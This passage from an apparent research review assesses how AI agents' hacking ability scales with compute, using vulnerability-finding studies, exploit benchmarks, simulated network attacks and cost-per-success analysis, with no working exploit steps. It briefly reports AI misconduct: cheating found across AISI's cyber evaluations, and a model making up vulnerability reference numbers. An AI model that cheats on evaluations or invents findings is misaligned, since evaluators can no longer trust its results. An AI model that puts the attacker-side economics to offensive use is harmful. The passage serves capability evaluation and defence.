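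Repeated runs can add almost nothing on easy code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each. They compared the results with those of a conventional scanner that their employer, Snyk, sells. Of the 158 Claude findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. The other 161 findings were less consistent, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five.

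More thinking didn't help much either. Going from medium to high effort doubled the cost of Claude Opus 4.6 but raised the share of the scanner's flaws that it found only from 68.0% to 68.2%. The chance of finding each flaw in a single attempt seems to have been close to either one or zero, so extra compute made little difference.

Repeated reports of a flaw are not a reliable sign that it is real. In one application in the study, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw in a function that never contacts a database. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that the scanner had missed and that is probably real.

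### Flaws that cause no crash

Some of the most damaging flaws never make a program fail. A business-logic flaw, for example, lets someone do something the program's rules should forbid, such as reading another customer's records. An agent has to work out what those rules are before it can recognise the flaw.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 132 real flaws of this kind and removed the names and other details that would let a model recognise the software. Six agents each tried to find every flaw twice, once with access to the source code and once without. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Sixty-nine of the flaws were not found by any agent.

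The researchers then took ten of the unsolved flaws and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. They also added two newer models, for a total of 160 attempts. Eight attempts succeeded, on three of the ten flaws. Five of those eight had finished within the old limits, so at most three successes needed the higher limits.

Half of the successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not taken part in the first round, and half came from models that had previously failed on the same flaws. The model providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, so the test did not measure what that model could do.

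In the runs that Yang and colleagues describe, agents often spent the extra budget on wrong ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol used an hour and $27.62 testing one mistaken theory after another about a login system. Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls while cycling through guesses about old vulnerabilities, and made up reference numbers for them. The most common cause of failure in the main test, at 35%, was not working out which rule the program was supposed to enforce. Another 14% of failures came from misjudging a test result.

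Knowledge of the software helped far more than extra time. Restoring the product names for 20 of the flaws raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. Part of that gain came from models remembering how a product works or which flaws it had before. An attacker would normally know the target's name, so the anonymous scores may understate what these agents can do to well-known software, but they are a better guide to how well agents search unfamiliar code.

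### When a high bill is a bad sign

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents used their tokens in 200 runs on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must produce an input that triggers a real flaw in an open-source program and crashes it. Four agents attempted the same ten tasks, once without add-ons and once with each of four add-ons meant to save money.

Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and differed only in their scaffolds. Without add-ons, one solved all ten tasks for a total of $8.58. The other two solved five each, for $21.06 and $49.34. Failure probably explains some of the extra cost, because an agent can stop once it succeeds but keeps spending until its two-hour limit if it is stuck. The two expensive scaffolds also cut off old parts of the transcript, which may have forced the model to repeat work.

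Finding and understanding code used 43% of the 777 million tokens in the study, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it used 17%. These two tasks were also the most common obstacles in failed runs. The money-saving add-ons lowered the cost while maintaining the success rate in only 24% of comparisons.

Lu and colleagues then built an add-on that records what the agent has learned about the code, so that the agent doesn't have to work it out again. On 20 tasks, this lowered costs by 18% for one agent and 24% for another without reducing their success. The same model can therefore achieve the same success with fewer tokens, and an evaluator who uses an inefficient scaffold will overestimate how many tokens the model needs.

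The comparison of the four agents covers only ten tasks, with one run of each. It is good evidence that spending alone predicts success poorly when scaffolds differ, but it doesn't show how one of these agents would perform with a larger budget.

### More tokens or better models?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave only a limited group of organisations access because of the model's skill at hacking. AISI then reported that Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and that models were still improving as their token budgets grew.

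In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Drew Breunig concluded from this that defenders would have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers do. He compared security to proof of work, the system that secures Bitcoin, in which computers compete to find a number that passes a test and the one that makes more guesses is more likely to win. "You don't get points for being clever," he wrote. "You win by paying more." His price of $12,500 per attempt is too high, apparently because he priced every token at the rate for newly generated text.

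Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, replied that the analogy was wrong. Enough guesses will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle. But a model run repeatedly on the same code runs out of different things to try, he argued, and after that it is limited by its intelligence. If a bug is beyond that limit, the chance of finding it is effectively zero. He expected the advantage to go to whoever gets better models sooner.

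Sanfilippo's example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw, since fixed, allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. Finding it requires seeing how three apparently harmless things combine to create a serious problem: a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a piece of code that should never run. Sanfilippo said that weaker models sometimes name one or two of these without understanding how they combine. He tried GPT-OSS-120b, a small open model, and concluded that it was only matching patterns.

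#### What the OpenBSD flaw cost

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search in which Mythos Preview found the flaw. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

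Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so these figures don't imply a success rate of one in a thousand. Perhaps only one or two runs looked at the file containing the flaw. The thousand runs were needed mainly to cover all the files, and the chance that an agent looking at the right file would find the flaw could be anything from low to almost certain. The search therefore shows that a large budget was useful, as Breunig's argument requires, but it doesn't show how much repeated runs on the same file would help. It also included no weaker model for comparison.

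In a separate test that compared models, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the most serious category ten times, and the other two never did. Because each model had only one run per entry point, the test doesn't show how much of the gap extra attempts would have closed.

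#### Can small models find it?

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, offered the strongest evidence against Sanfilippo's example. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contains the OpenBSD flaw. In a single call, GPT-OSS-120b identified the complete chain of causes and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's. Kimi K2 identified part of the chain, and the other six failed, including one that labeled the code secure.

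So at least one small model has some chance of explaining this flaw when it is analyzing the right function. That contradicts Sanfilippo's result with the same model, although neither reported enough attempts to estimate how often it succeeds.

However, choosing the function was a large part of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received detailed context and hints about which kinds of bug to consider. Fort himself says these tests did not involve finding flaws in a whole codebase.

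Finding a flaw is also weaker evidence of skill if the model reports flaws in sound code too. All eight models found another flaw that Anthropic had discovered, this one in the FreeBSD operating system. A reader then pointed out that one of them still reported a flaw after the code had been fixed. Fort tested six models three times each on the fixed code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and three models were wrong every time.

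AISLE's follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, removed some of the hints. It describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine each file separately and then review its own findings. Given the whole file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models each found it in at least one of three runs, and most no longer reported it in the fixed version. The scanner then went through about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core and produced hundreds of candidates. A closer review of the top 30 to 40 found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers have confirmed. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD and the comparisons between models, cost under $100 in model fees.

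This is good evidence for wide, cheap searches, but the same report includes flaws that none of the models detected. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He reports no similar test on the OpenBSD flaw, so it is unclear whether a small model would find it without help.

#### How far spending can protect a defender

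The results partly support both views. In the Windows tests, the strongest model, Sol, was still finding many new bugs at the end of its budget, which fits Breunig's view. Grok and DeepSeek had nearly stopped finding new ones, and in many cases a model read the flawed code and missed the bug, which fits Sanfilippo's view. The business-logic results also favour Sanfilippo's view, because ten times the money led to very few extra successes.

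But the data don't fit his account, which treats intelligence as a single level, with each model able to find everything that a weaker one can. GLM found a Windows bug that six other models missed when reading the same code, and 14% of the flaws in the web service were found by only one of the models. Running several different models can therefore find flaws that a larger budget for the best one might miss.

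AISLE's chief executive, Vlcek, takes a third position in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. He argues that people who use the same public models will find the same easy flaws, which makes those flaws nearly worthless to an attacker. The valuable flaws are those only one party knows about. As evidence that these are still hard to find, he points to the top price brokers pay for a working attack, which rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million today.

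The Snyk results support Vlcek's point about easy flaws, since the same ones came up run after run. On Windows, separate runs of the same model often found different bugs. The broker prices are weaker evidence, because they could also have risen through greater demand for such attacks or because phones and browsers have become harder to break into. Vlcek's company also sells the service he recommends.

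A short calculation shows what outspending an attacker would achieve if both sides used the same model. Suppose the attacker's whole budget has a chance q of missing a particular flaw. A defender who makes r times as many independent attempts misses it with a chance of q<sup>r</sup>. The chance that the defender misses the flaw and the attacker finds it is

q<sup>r</sup>(1 − q)

The chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed is highest when q = r/(r + 1), because the defender nearly always finds easier flaws and the attacker rarely finds harder ones. If both sides spend the same, this chance is at most 25% for any one flaw. The maximum falls to 3.5% if the defender spends ten times as much, and to 0.4% if it spends a hundred times as much. Outspending the attacker therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee safety. If a large program had a hundred flaws of the worst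 difficulty, and the defender spent ten times as much as the attacker and fixed everything it found, the attacker would still find about three or four.

This protection disappears if the attacker has a better model. A flaw that the defender's model effectively never finds will stay open however much the defender spends, and the attacker may find it cheaply. The difference in bugs found can be large even between models that cost about the same to run. In the Windows test, a defender using Grok would have spent $4,120 and found 25 bugs, while an attacker using Sol would have spent $4,318 and found 116.

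## Exploits and multi-step attacks on test networks

An attacker who finds a flaw that crashes a program must still turn it into an exploit that gives them control, and then use that control to reach something of value. Researchers test these skills separately, and the tasks differ in how easily an agent can tell whether it is making progress.

An exploit-development task starts from a known flaw. The agent works on a private copy of the program, so it can test each idea quickly. It can also make partial progress, such as reading a small piece of memory that should be out of reach, and build on that.

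Capture-the-flag tasks are contained challenges. Finding the hidden string proves success, but until then a half-finished solution can look much like a wrong one.

In a simulated network, called a cyber range, the agent starts with access to one machine and works towards a goal many steps away. Each new password or machine is a clear gain, but it may not help the agent reach the goal.

### Larger budgets on contained challenges

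In March 2026, AISI published a study with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Each organization ran models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private cyber challenges, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model responding and acting. Both compacted long transcripts so that attempts could continue.

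Success rates on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were first solved when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones, which often lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

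Later gains therefore take far more tokens than early ones. AISI's hypothetical model goes from 5% success with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If it stayed on such a line, it would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

AISI listed several limits of its study, which covered only cyber tasks. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although models with similar scaffolds differed in how well they used a large budget. It made enough attempts to show that success rises, but too few to estimate the rates precisely, so more attempts could shift the curves and their plateaus.

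None of McFadyen and colleagues' capture-the-flag curves had flattened, which supports the main result. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Contained challenges are also becoming too easy to measure the best models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes in tests like these may not reflect hacking skill.

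### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run code without permission and use that code to retrieve a secret string. An AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw.

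Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the developers' safeguards and the targets' standard defenses turned off. The researchers then turned the targets' defenses back on and reran each agent on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved with defenses off | Solved again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
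| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |

Standard defenses clearly help, but the drop probably overstates their effect, because an agent that solved a task by luck the first time might have failed the second time even without the defenses.

The scoring also understates what the agents could do. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, but in many cases they used a different flaw from the one in the task. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, and by that standard the two models were nearly equal.

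The researchers gave two of the models six hours per task to see how much extra time helps. Opus 4.6 found about 15 exploits within 30 minutes and then almost nothing more. Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well after two hours and showed no clear plateau.

The overlap figures that Wang and colleagues report imply that all the two-hour runs together solved 190 tasks. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Some of the 49 extra tasks may have needed the longer limit, but others may have needed only another try. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so it is unclear how close the best models are to exploiting all the flaws that can be exploited.

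#### How far the agents got

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests where agents get stuck when exploiting 41 flaws in V8, all with the standard defenses on. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The agent can submit its work any number of times, and a program reports which capabilities the agent has demonstrated.

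Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. The table shows the number of flaws on which at least one run reached each level. V8's sandbox limits what an attacker can do with a corrupted part of memory.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control beyond the sandbox | Ran chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
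| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 would have scored fairly close to Mythos Preview on a benchmark that counted crashes as successes, but zero, like Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, on one that counted only complete exploits. GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit with OpenAI's own scaffold.

Mythos Preview's success rate on ExploitBench is much higher than on the V8 tasks in ExploitGym, where it solved 17 of 185 with defenses on. ExploitBench uses a different set of flaws and gives the agent the developers' fix for the flaw, three runs and detailed feedback. Absolute success rates therefore depend heavily on the setup, and forecasters should not combine figures from the two benchmarks into one curve.

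The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, has since run ExploitBench on newer models. CAISI (2026) reports that the most capable models used an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choice. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from July 2026, did so with none.

### Giving up or reaching a limit

The weaker models in ExploitBench usually stalled before they ran out of turns. They stalled at many points, often with much of the budget left. An agent that stops early may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may have given up.

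Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of giving up in ExploitGym. It solved only seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable.

Lee and Brumley prompted agents to continue or to submit what they had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs. Mythos Preview completed 16 exploits instead of 18, a difference that could be chance.

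A 300-turn limit leaves few turns to observe what happens after an agent gives up. Kang, Gwon and Park raised the limit to 2,000 turns in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) and tested two open-weight models. Under ExploitBench's normal rule, a run ends when the model replies without taking an action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended 97% of its runs this way and MiMo-V2.6-Pro ended 93%, so a higher turn limit alone would have made almost no difference.

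The researchers then told the models to carry on after each such reply and compacted their transcripts when necessary. Across all 41 flaws, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 of the 16 capabilities per run, and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4. A third setup managed the transcript in a way meant to stop the models from getting stuck.

The next table covers the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited in Lee and Brumley's tests. It shows the average share of the 16 capabilities that each model demonstrated in at least one of three runs.

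| Model | Normal stopping | Continued | Continued with better transcript management |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

When the agents decided when to stop, neither model exploited any of the 21 flaws to run code of its choice. With the third setup, DeepSeek did so on two flaws and MiMo on five. In a safety evaluation that ended when the agents stopped, both models would have appeared to lack the most dangerous capability in the benchmark.

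The models' assessments of their own limits were also unreliable. Their summaries sometimes described a capability as impossible to achieve, but DeepSeek later achieved it in about 11% of such cases and MiMo in about 14%. These rates were about half those in runs without such an assessment, so the assessments had some basis.

The gains from continuing also shrank over time. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. Its gains were half as large on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had not fully exploited as on the other 21.

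The first flat stretch in these models' curves came from the models giving up, and a better scaffold could remove much of it. The later one looks more like a real limit, though it also depends partly on the scaffold, since better transcript management improved results. The study covers only two models and one kind of target. Other models may give up less often, as Mythos Preview seems to.

### Attacking a simulated network

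AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four connected parts of a corporate network, and the attacker's goal is to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model below had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Results published | Attempts completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
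| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. Three completions in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be chance. But AISI also found that the newer version completed "Cooling Tower", its range for industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The first version had got stuck there before reaching the industrial equipment.

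As of mid-2026, models had completed "The Last Ones" only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, and so could not have used completions to compare them.

#### Average steps and the chance of finishing

AISI's charts for the range plot the average number of steps completed against tokens. This average starts to rise long before any attempt succeeds, so it can give an early warning, but it does not show how likely a model is to finish. If every attempt stalls at step 20 instead of step 10, the average doubles but the chance of finishing is still zero.

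The chance of finishing can also rise much faster than the average number of steps completed. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing every step and stops at its first failure. Raising that chance from 90% to 95% increases the average from about 9 steps to about 15, and the chance of completing all 32 from 3% to 19%.

Real ranges are less even, and the published results suggest that a few hard steps matter a great deal. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6, which never finished. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the average therefore came from the three attempts that got past the hard steps and finished.

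The curves also become less reliable at large budgets, because AISI ran fewer long attempts for some models. Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

According to AISI, the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that it plateaued near the top of the range, but this may only be because it had few steps left to complete, since no model can score more than 32.

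#### Open-weight models

Developers can monitor closed models and block users, but they lose that control once anyone can download a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examines how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

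AISI points out that such curves do not show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long attack on track. More tokens or a better scaffold might fix the second problem but would help less with the first.

Kimi K3 completed the range a few weeks later. Its developer had released it on July 16, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range. Kimi K3 was less reliable than the best closed models. CAISI reports that the top two completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts, and that the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with Kimi K3's 17. Even a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is useful to an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

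### What the ranges leave out

These ranges do not test whether an attacker can try again unnoticed. They have no defenders, start the agent inside the network, and impose no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Their designers have also made sure that a route to the goal exists. A real network may have no such route, in which case more compute would not help. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the results don't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

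In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, a security company whose model was one of the defenders. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero. In a military simulation, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one.

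The defender helped less on a simulated company network, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of about three and reduced the number of machines compromised by 45%. When a smaller model defended the same network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results show that a defender can make a large difference, but they come from only a few scenarios. The defenders could also change the machines' settings and fix weaknesses during the attack. On a test network with a planted route to the goal, those changes can block the route even if nobody catches the attacker. Sessions on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks lasted a fixed 60 minutes, so they don't show whether a larger budget would have helped the attacker recover.

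Detection would probably make success rise less steeply with compute. Suppose each action on the network has a 0.1% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. An attack that needs 200 actions would escape detection 82% of the time, but one that needs 2,000 would escape only 14% of the time. Larger budgets add successes that come late in long attempts, and detection would prevent the largest share of these. Repeated attempts would also help less, because a defender who has noticed one attack can close the route before the next.

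An attacker could avoid part of this by spending the extra compute on planning, which sets off no alarms. Attackers who don't care which network they breach can also move on to another after being caught, so the curves for undefended ranges may still be a fair guide to the risk for the weakest networks.

Exploit development is much less exposed to defenders, because the attacker works on a private copy of the target. The compute curves for ExploitGym and ExploitBench should therefore carry over to real attacks better than the curves for ranges, at least until the attacker uses the finished exploit on someone else's machine.

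## What a success costs, and trading training for inference

An attacker who develops exploits on a private copy can keep trying until the money runs out, so a low success rate protects the target only if attempts are expensive.

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is C/p. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from the company's cyber challenges.

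| Challenge | Success rate | Average attempt | Average successful attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Plenty of criminals could afford either sum, even with success rates below 5%. The sums are averages, so an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of solving the first challenge should budget about $670. A success on the second challenge costs four times as much as one on the first, despite the higher success rate, partly because Irregular let each attempt run for 1,000 turns instead of 100.

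When every attempt fails, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the total spent still sets a rough floor for it. After n failures, the success rate per attempt, p, could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the money spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 on a few dozen failed attempts can say that a success probably costs more than $3,300 with that model, scaffold and budget. If the evaluator stops after spending $2, the floor is only about $0.67, which rules out very little.

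Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can choose among many targets and retry without consequences. It is much less useful for a state attacking one well-defended system, where the first failure may alert the defender.

### When to stop an attempt

Cost per success should first fall and then rise as the budget per attempt grows, and AISI and Irregular saw this pattern on their difficult challenges. With a very small budget, nearly every attempt ends too early to succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, which lowers the cost. Eventually, most of the attempts still running have made a fatal mistake or are stuck on something the model can't do, and extra tokens mainly make the failures more expensive.

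The lowest point has a simple interpretation. Let F(b) be the share of attempts that succeed within b tokens, f(b) the rate at which F rises at that point, and A(b) the average number of tokens an attempt uses if it stops on success. Cost per success in tokens is A(b)/F(b), and at its minimum

f(b) / (1 − F(b)) = F(b) / A(b)

The left side is the chance per token that an attempt still running is about to succeed. The right side is the average number of successes per token from starting fresh attempts. An attempt is worth continuing while the left side is larger.

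The Cybench results from Kassianik and colleagues show the rising part of the curve. With a cap of $0.80 per attempt, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 89 of 117 attempts, at about $0.34 per success. Raising the cap to $2.10 produced 12 more successes and increased the average to $0.48. Those 12 cost about $1.54 each, more than four times the earlier average but still very little for someone who needs one of them.

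### What the average hides

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Short attempts seem more efficient here. They use at most 40 million tokens per success on average (2 million / 0.05), while long attempts use up to 167 million (50 million / 0.3).

Both figures are upper limits because successful attempts stop early. The correction is modest, though, because the 70% of long attempts that fail each use all 50 million tokens. Long attempts therefore use at least 118 million tokens per success.

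The more serious problem is that the same two success rates can describe very different sets of tasks. Suppose every task has a 5% chance of success in a short attempt and a 30% chance in a long one. Twenty-five short attempts use no more tokens than one long attempt, and at least one of them succeeds 72% of the time, so short attempts are clearly better.

Now suppose the model always solves 5% of the tasks within 2 million tokens, always needs between 2 and 50 million for another 25%, and can never solve the rest. The averages are identical, but 25 short attempts at every task still solve only 5% of them, and more attempts would not help. Short attempts never solve the tasks in the middle group, so the number of tokens per success on those tasks is infinite.

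Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. Some tasks in AISI's study with Irregular needed more than 10 million tokens, and the 32-step network attack needed at least 30 million. An evaluator therefore has to calculate cost per success separately for each task, because an average over easier exploits can badly understate the cost of the one an attacker needs.

The average cost per success can also make a model look efficient when it refuses most attempts. In Kassianik and colleagues' first run, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at almost no cost. Its 11 successes cost about $0.14 each, the lowest figure for any model they tested.

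### The price of a 100-million-token run

Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, corrects Drew Breunig's figure of $12,500 for the cost of each Mythos Preview attempt at AISI's network attack. Breunig priced all 100 million tokens at the output rate of $125 per million, but most tokens in a long attempt are input from rereading the transcript, which costs $25 per million. An earlier version of Crosley's post had the $12,500 figure in its title.

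AISI published prices for runs of this length in its July report on open-weight models. It paired Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last column below covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | 100-million-token run | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | $6.12 |
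| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

An Opus run costs $85, or $0.85 per million tokens, which is well below even the model's listed input price of $5. This is probably because developers give a large discount on text their systems have recently processed, and the discount covers most of the rereading.

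None of the four models in the table completed the network attack in AISI's tests, so the table gives the price per run, not per success. Crosley found no published price for a completed run. Mythos Preview's listed prices are five times those of Opus, which suggests about $425 per run. At that price, its three completions in ten attempts would cost roughly $1,400 each, and the newer version's six in ten about $700 each. Breunig's figure would have implied about $42,000 per completion at the three-in-ten rate. Anthropic has since priced Mythos 5 and 5.1 at 60% less per token than Mythos Preview.

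A low price per run doesn't guarantee a low price per success. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but those 70 runs are no use to an attacker if they all stall at the same step. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, told Johnson that cheaper models can now overtake frontier models when given more time (*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026). Half a year earlier, he said, an open-source model on a long, complex task "would just get lost". XBOW sells automated security testing, but his account fits AISI's finding that older models gained little from large budgets.

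### How fast prices fall

The price of a fixed capability falls quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match each of several older models on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the full range was 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, which ends in early 2025, and Epoch AI warned that they might not continue.

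Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall in price, about 5- to 10-fold a year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a lower price per token counts for less if the model uses more tokens. They also covered a later period, April 2024 to November 2025, and many more models. For software repairs they had only 13 data points, and the estimate was so uncertain that the price might not have fallen at all.

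How fast the price falls depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The next table shows how long it would take, at some of these rates, for the price of a capability that costs $1 million today to fall to $1,000.

| Measurement | Yearly fall in price | Time to fall from $1 million to $1,000 |
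|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest GPQA Diamond scores | 1.7-fold | 13 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond overall | 5.3-fold | 4.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA Diamond scores | 31-fold | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 1.9 years |
| Ruiloba Portilla, broad index | 73-fold | 1.6 years |

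Ruiloba Portilla's figure is a median, and other ways of averaging the same data give very different results. Ruiloba Portilla also calculated an average that gave more weight to the more precise estimates, which came to 32,000-fold a year, mostly because of one score level where the very expensive o1 was the starting point. Without that level, the average was 27-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a 3-fold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition between providers. They also found that the cost of reaching the best score available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can happen at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the record score becomes ten times more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026)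 makes a related point in reply to Ord's argument that scaling up reinforcement learning leaves models permanently more expensive to use.

Rising spending also accounts for part of the improvement in benchmark scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software.

A capability has no price trend until some model reaches it. METR (2026) notes that new models, besides doing the same things for less, seem to reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price, so a single efficiency figure may not describe all progress. A forecaster can use these rates to estimate when a capability will spread to poorer attackers, but not when it will first appear.

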